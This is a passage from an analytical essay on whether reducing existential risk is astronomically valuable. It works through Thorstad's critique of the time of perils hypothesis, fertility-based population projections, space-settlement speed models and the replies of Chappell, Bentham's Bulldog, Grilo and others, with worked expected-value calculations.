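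That is more than Thorstad's benchmark but still cheap for the many governments that value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits at 5% a year, which gives almost no weight to distant generations, Model 1 still gave $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. Background risk therefore undermines the claim that biosecurity does more good per dollar than the best global health charities. It does not undermine the claim that rich countries should pay for biosecurity if Model 1 is about right, but under Models 2 and 3 that claim is doubtful too.

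Ord thought it reasonable to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and called it more contentious to assume that risk stays high. He noted that even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would add more than a million years to humanity's expected lifespan. Another reader asked why persistent high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this the central point of disagreement. The time of perils hypothesis raises the same question.

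Ord was more interested in an objection from one of Thorstad's footnotes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate N and L separately and then multiply them, even though a riskier future is likely to be shorter. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a 2% biological risk and hardly any life-years to come, and the other with no biological risk and 2 × 10¹⁶ life-years. The averages are 1% and 10¹⁶ life-years, and their product suggests that biosecurity is extremely valuable, yet biosecurity would save few life-years in either future. This objection deserved a place in the main text because it doesn't assume that risk will stay at 20%.

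### How many people will there be?

Longtermists usually estimate the future population by multiplying the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might spend there. Greaves and MacAskill assume ten billion people per century on Earth for 10,000 centuries, which gives 10¹⁴ future lives. Their figures are 10²⁷ for the solar system and 10³⁶ for the Milky Way. Thorstad objects that these are estimates of how many people there could be, while demographers try to predict how many there will be.

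Worldwide fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. The population eventually shrinks if fertility stays below about two, and the rate was already 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.1 in South Korea in 2022. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected future births assuming that fertility worldwide settles at 1.66. Each generation is then about 83% as large as the one before, so all later generations, however many there are, add up to only about five times the size of the first. They project 20 to 30 billion further births, even if no catastrophe ever happens. A fertility rate of 1.8 would also give about 30 billion.

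The published chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism*, warns that a few centuries of population decline could leave only a few hundred million people, and that a disaster might then not need to be huge to prevent a flourishing future. In that case, depopulation would increase existential risk as well as reduce what is at stake.

The population correction changes little, however, for someone who thinks existential risk is high. With ten billion lives per century and a constant 20% risk per century, the expected number of future lives is only about 40 billion. At 0.1% risk per century, the same population gives 10¹³ expected lives, about 400 times as many as Geruso and Spears project, so the correction matters much more to someone who thinks risk is low.

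Their projection also changes which disasters matter most. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that in standard population models it is not. If a population tends to grow back to the size its environment can support, a war that kills a tenth of humanity has little effect on the number of people who ever live. If births instead depend on the number of parents, the same war prevents about a tenth of all future births, while extinction prevents all of them. Thorstad reports their finding that the effect of such shocks on future lives could be within one or two orders of magnitude of the effect of extinction. He adds that raising the birth rate could matter far more than preventing extinction if the population could in principle be much larger than now projected.

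The philosopher Richard Chappell doubts that standard population models hold once there are artificial wombs and robot nannies. If having children is much less of a burden on parents, a population is more likely to recover from a shock. Thorstad replies to technological optimism in general that washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and much shorter working hours did not stop the decline in fertility. Dao (2025), in *Artificial Wombs Will Save Lives Not Birth Rates*, expects artificial wombs to save babies but not to raise fertility enough to stop depopulation. In the forum thread *How do longtermists respond to with a whimper depopulation*, one participant said that most childless people they knew would not press a button that produced a baby at no cost. The participant thought robot nannies might do more if they reduced the time parents feel they should spend with their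 children.

Another possibility is that groups with high birth rates will gradually become the majority. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, that children often don't adopt their parents' norms about family size, and that the process would take centuries. These are good reasons not to count on a recovery, but weaker reasons to expect fertility to stay below replacement for as long as humanity lasts, which the total of 20 to 30 billion requires. Ord thought carrying capacity was a better guide to the distant future than today's trend extended over millions of years, and that allowing for a permanent collapse would barely change the expected value. If a collapse is 90% likely, for instance, the expected number of lives falls only about tenfold.

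### Settling the stars, slowly

Thorstad also tests a model that ignores falling birth rates altogether. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared two ways to spend a million dollars. One gives people alive today 10,000 extra years of healthy life for certain. The other raises by p the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, after which it settles space in every direction at a speed s. As Thorstad presents it, the second option is worth

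p ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(st)) e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where vₑ is the value of life on Earth, vₛ is the value of each settled star system (5% of Earth's), n(st) is the number of stars within the distance st that settlers have reached by time t, and r is here the risk of extinction per year. The integral runs until the universe can no longer support human life.

Tarsney sets s at a tenth of the speed of light. The long-term option then wins if the annual risk is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad objects that settlers don't move on the moment they arrive, because people usually migrate when land and opportunities run short. He allows a colony a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to the next star, about five light-years away. Expansion slows to 0.005 of the speed of light, and the long-term option wins only if the annual risk is below 0.0000145, or about 0.15% per century.

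The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of distance, so while settlement is still within our galaxy, its value is roughly proportional to s³/r⁴. Expanding twenty times more slowly divides that value by 8,000, but a risk about nine and a half times lower would offset this. The thousand-year delay is a guess, and Thorstad calls it optimistic. But the speed of a frontier depends on the people most eager to leave, who may not wait for overcrowding. Even a 1% chance that Tarsney's speed is right would contribute about eighty times as much value from settlement as the slower speed would if it were certain.

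Thorstad suspects that published models omit other important factors too, which would make it hard to know how valuable reducing existential risk is. One factor that could raise the value is digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers. He leaves them out of his population estimates because nobody knows whether they are possible or likely, or how much their lives would be worth. But he says his argument makes them more important. Longtermists already valued them because a region could support more digital minds than humans. Digital minds might also be much more likely than humans to reach the numbers a region could support, because their makers could program them to value expansion. Longtermists might then have reason to prioritize the safety of digital populations over that of future humans, an implication Thorstad leaves readers to judge.

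Digital minds could copy themselves, so fertility trends are no guide to how many there would be, and they would not need a thousand years to fill a new colony. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the solar system is 10¹⁹ lives per century, a billion times their figure for Earth. If digital minds reached that number within ten centuries, and their lives were worth as much as ours, they would produce the early billionfold increase that gives risk reduction astronomical value even for someone who expects existential risk to stay high.

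## Whether a small chance of a safe future is enough

Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils hypothesis matter less if the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, as Chappell replied in an October 2025 essay. He argued that even a 1% chance of enormous value makes the expected value high, unless the other 99% includes something comparably bad. He thinks critics of longtermism tend to calculate from only the model they find most credible, which he later called the "best model fallacy". To show that the expected value is low, they would have to show that every model on which it is high is vanishingly improbable.

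Consider a 10% cut in this century's risk, with that risk at 20%. Suppose you give 99% credence to constant risk, which makes the cut worth 0.1v. You give the remaining 1% to a time of perils that lasts two centuries and ends with a risk of 0.01% per century, which makes it worth 160v. The expected value is

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v.

The 1% supplies nearly all of this, as Chappell would expect, but 1.7v is hardly astronomical. If the post-peril risk is instead one in a hundred million, the total is about 16,000v. Other combinations give these values:

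| Credence in a two-century time of perils | Post-peril risk 0.01% | One in a million | One in a hundred million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16v | 1,600v | 160,000v |
| 1% | 1.7v | 160v | 16,000v |
| One in 10,000 | 0.12v | 1.7v | 160v |
| One in a million | 0.10v | 0.12v | 1.7v |

Once the time of perils hypothesis accounts for most of the expected value, a tenfold safer future makes up for a tenfold lower credence. So some of the 1% credence, though not necessarily all of it, has to go to a future that is extremely safe, not just safer than today. If you spread it evenly over post-peril risks of 1%, 0.1% and so on down to one in a hundred million, the cut in risk is worth about 2,500v, and nine-tenths of that comes from the safest case.

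Bentham's Bulldog argued along the same lines in December 2025, starting from 10⁵² future lives. Even if that number has only a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation. Continuing risk might reduce that by a factor of 100, and doubts about population by another factor of 100. The expected value would still be very large unless the probability of a big future shrinks as fast as its value grows, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks nobody can be confident enough that it does.

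The same post adds that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. A commenter replied that this chance exists whatever we do, so every action would have infinite expected value and the calculation couldn't rank them. Another noticed that the argument for longtermism used to require only that dangerous technology threatens a large future, but now also requires that the technology be able to remove nearly all other risks. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have no reason to accept that added premise.

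### Falling risk and unknown risk

Constant risk is itself a strong assumption. Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), starts from the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That gives about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which he finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he finds much too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. An annual risk of 0.01% would give a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the two estimates are equally credible, the chance is the average of almost zero and 37%, or about 18%. A constant annual risk of 0.017%, close to Ng's figure, would give the same result. Over long periods, the lowest plausible rate dominates the average because the chance of survival at higher rates becomes negligible.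 Shulman made this point in the discussion of Thorstad's 2022 post, citing the climate economist Martin Weitzman.

A commenter on Chappell's essay argued that the charge of overconfidence applies to both sides. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10⁻²⁰ sounds wildly overconfident, but so does giving it 10%, because that requires thinking extinction in the fiftieth century almost impossible if humanity survives that long. Chappell suggested that the risk could be one in a thousand in the fiftieth century and halve every century after that. The commenter replied that it would then be about 10⁻¹⁸ by the hundredth century.

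The commenter then withdrew the objection after seeing that expected value is unbounded even if the risk in the Nth century falls only as 1/N, to about 1% in the hundredth century and 0.1% in the thousandth. The chance of surviving N centuries is then roughly proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. This argument doesn't require assuming that extinction is absurdly unlikely in any particular century.

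The sum grows very slowly, however. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the one after, and so on. The first billion years are then worth only about 58v in expectation, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 1.5v. The value of the cut becomes astronomical if later centuries are also worth more than earlier ones. If the Nth century is worth Nv, the same cut is worth about a million v.

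The reason the risk falls also matters. The risk may be constant, and only our estimate of it may fall because our survival suggests it was low all along. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then still worth only fv, even if the future's expected value is infinite. For example, if we treat every constant risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of surviving N centuries is 1/(N + 1) and the future's expected value is infinite, but a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth only 0.1v.

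A commenter on Thorstad's post warned against "borrowing" risk reduction from permanently vulnerable worlds and value from permanently safe ones. For example, if constant risks of 20% and 0.01% are equally likely, multiplying a 10% cut in the average risk by the average value of survival gives about 50v, which is 500 times the correct value.

Averaging Stern's rate with Ng's therefore lengthens the expected future without making a proportional cut more valuable. The longtermist needs some chance that risk is high now and low later. Chappell's 1% is such a chance, and Rendall offers a reason to believe in it. He distinguishes dangers such as nuclear war, which last as long as the weapons do, from transitions such as building superintelligent AI, which humanity may have to survive only once. If all of a 20% risk came from one transition this century and the later risk were 0.01%, a 10% cut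 would be worth 200v. Rendall thinks one could reasonably put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%, but he offers this as a personal judgement. He also points out that superintelligent AI may be impossible. That would make a long future more likely, but it would not make reducing AI risk more valuable, since there would be no such risk to reduce.

### What a changing risk adds

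Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the Simple Model so that each year has its own risk and value. An action cuts the risk by a fraction for a chosen number of years, called its persistence. In one example, the risk is 20% over the next hundred years and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of human life at its present value.

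A more realistic action might cut the risk by a hundredth of one percent for five years. Its value, again in years of human life at present value, depends on how risk and value change:

| Path of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 55,000 | 8,600 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 44,000 | 7,000 |
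| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 200 |

The action is 18 times as valuable under a time of perils as under constant risk if value stays the same, and about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows cubically. Under the exponential decline that Muñoz Morán chose, it is barely more valuable than under constant risk, so we can't infer much from falling risk without knowing how fast and how far it falls. A second perilous period reduces the action's value by only about a fifth. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shares Thorstad's worry that risk will rise again, although a relapse every twenty centuries would reduce the value far more than a single relapse.

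The value of an action also depends on how long its effects last. If there is one perilous period and value stays constant, an action whose effects last fifty years is worth ten times as much as one whose effects last five. Extending the effects to 500 years only doubles the value, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have effects lasting longer than fifty years, because politics or technology may undo them and somebody else would often have done the same thing a little later.

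In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) challenges the assumption, shared by all these models, that people saved by an action go on to face the same prospects as any other survivors. He thinks reducing near-term risk mainly makes slightly later extinction more likely. In the discussion under Mathers's post, he wrote that it is easier to lower the risk of extinction in 2025 by postponing extinction to 2026 than by postponing it until humanity has colonised the universe. So a vast future may be quite plausible and still be very hard to make more likely.

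Chappell replied to Grilo that postponement is only one possibility, and that the expected value comes from the cases in which survivors reach lasting safety. Grilo answered that people guess the weights of such cases without regard to the stakes, and compared this to asking seven-year-olds which power of distance gravity follows. If 60% choose the right answer, −2, while 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200, the average is −45.2. Even if each wrong answer gets a weight of only 3%, the average is about −8.5.

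Grilo has found a real gap, because the relevant S is the value of the future in worlds that survive only because of the action, and those worlds may be more fragile than the average surviving one. How much more fragile depends on the danger. A deflected asteroid won't strike next year, but stopping one reckless laboratory may leave others at work. In one illustration in Grilo's post, the added probability shrinks exponentially as the value of the future grows, so the gain from the largest futures is practically zero. But that assumes the conclusion, and it would be wrong for any danger that humanity has to survive only once.

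### What probability does the hypothesis deserve?

Thorstad answered Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog on 26 December 2025, in *The nontrivial probability gambit*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He objects that they give implausible claims a probability large enough to matter without offering new evidence. Very high value estimates rely on versions of the time of perils hypothesis that combine several strong claims: existential risk is 10–20% this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or a billion years. The estimates also make ambitious assumptions about population and welfare. He sees no obvious reason to give the whole combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. Since rival claims about the future can't all be true, most of them must have tiny probabilities, so he treats a tiny probability as the default.

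He also argues that anyone can keep making up such claims. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward from God is reason enough to believe, and critics answered that another god might punish believers. Thorstad's counterpart to this punishing god is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He might give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He argues that large stakes alone don't give a scenario any weight, so we have to debate how likely the scenarios are.

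In the comments on the Reflective Altruism post, David Mathers argued that the comparison was unfair. He thought there were many ways for risk to be high briefly and then very low, whereas the time of carols is as oddly specific as a prediction that a crate-stacking robot on Mars will be nicknamed Carol. People also want humanity to survive and will work towards it, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. And longtermists argue separately that current risk is high, so Thorstad can't count that claim as an unsupported addition. A further objection is that the remaining claims may not be independent. An AI system able to cut risk ten-thousandfold might also be able to keep it there, so the probability that both claims are true could be much higher than the product of their separate probabilities. However, the 16,000v in the example requires risk to fall by more than seven orders of magnitude,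 a stronger claim than the one Thorstad describes.

Another commenter, TFD, objected that a small chance of a very good outcome doesn't guarantee a high expected value, because bad outcomes may offset it. For instance, a normal distribution with a mean of zero includes enormous positive values. Chappell had allowed for this exception, but he thought dystopias like the time of carols were far less credible than the time of perils. Preventing extinction makes both lasting dystopias and lasting good futures possible, so its value depends on their relative probability. If an equally long and equally bad future is a tenth as likely as the good one, the 16,000v falls to 14,400v, and it falls to zero only if the two are equally likely.

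Chappell mainly complained that Thorstad had misread him. His essay explained how to handle uncertainty between models, and its 1% was an illustration. He added that the published paper he was answering had claimed only that the arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive, not that its probability is negligible. He is right about the paper. *High risk, low reward* calls the hypothesis "not well supported", which is compatible with a 1% chance of its being true. Thorstad had suggested a presumption of a million to one or more on the forum in 2022, but he left it out of the paper.

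Thorstad replied that academic readers know that uncertainty matters and dislike being told what probabilities to assign. If he had written that the hypothesis has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, they would rightly have objected that he hadn't supported the number. He meant "inconclusive" to let them decide. Mathers pointed out that an author can tell readers how low the probability must be for the argument to succeed without giving his own estimate. That would have helped, because the required probability is so low. In the example with the safest future, the cut is worth 16,000v at a credence of 1% and 1.7v at one in a million, and the time of perils stops mattering only at around one in a billion.

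Thorstad and Chappell still disagree about who has to justify a probability. Thorstad wants longtermists to provide extended arguments before anyone gives their claims appreciable weight. Chappell calls this "stacking the deck", because it treats one side's priors as correct until the other overturns them. He finds Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonably plausible and thinks Thorstad is the one making extreme claims, such as assuming that humanity could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years. That overstates Thorstad's position. When a reader of his 2022 post proposed very rapid settlement, Thorstad was sceptical but said he wouldn't rule it out in principle.

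Chappell's point about priors seems right, but it doesn't show that 1% is a reasonable credence. In his essay, he leaves that question to others. Shulman sketches in a comment how safety might arise, but he doesn't estimate how likely each step is.

### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad has another answer that works even if each small probability is reasonable on its own. Longtermists can accept a low probability for the time of perils, and another for a large population, but each concession lowers the estimated value of reducing existential risk by orders of magnitude, and the reductions compound. He calls this approach "shedding zeroes", and his book *Beyond Longtermism*, still a manuscript in December 2025, is planned around it. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he contrasted the approach with "one shot objections" that claim to find a single fatal flaw.

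In another interview, which a participant quoted under Mathers's post, Thorstad described how his talks usually go. Longtermists say their projects are ten or fifteen orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. A listener concedes that there is only a one in 10⁸ chance of being right about population, and so gives up eight orders of magnitude. Then someone concedes that there is only a one in 10⁹ chance of being right about the time of perils, and gives up nine. Either concession alone would leave the projects ahead, but together they remove seventeen orders of magnitude, which is more than the claimed advantage.

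Whether longtermists' estimates of future lives stay large after being reduced depends on how large they were at the start. Dividing Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives on Earth by 10¹⁷ leaves a tenth of a life, but dividing 10⁵² lives by the same number leaves 10³⁵. To answer Bentham's Bulldog, Thorstad therefore mainly has to dispute the 0.01% chance given to a future with 10⁵² lives.

The concessions may also overlap. If aligned AI brought lasting safety, it might well make vast numbers of digital minds possible too. Someone who assigns a 1% chance to lasting safety and a 1% chance to an enormous population should multiply these probabilities only if they are independent. If one development would bring both, the chance of getting both could be close to 1%, and the second concession would barely lower the estimated value of reducing existential risk.

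Thorstad adds in the Reflective Altruism post that repeated concessions do even more damage outside expected value theory. Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. Condorcet set it at around 10⁻⁵, Borel at 10⁻⁶, and Bradley Monton recently at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. On its own, that chance meets Condorcet's threshold. Multiplying it by the one in 10⁹ for the time of perils gives 10⁻¹⁴, which meets only Monton's. If the one in 10⁸ for population is a separate doubt, the probability falls to 10⁻²², below all three thresholds.
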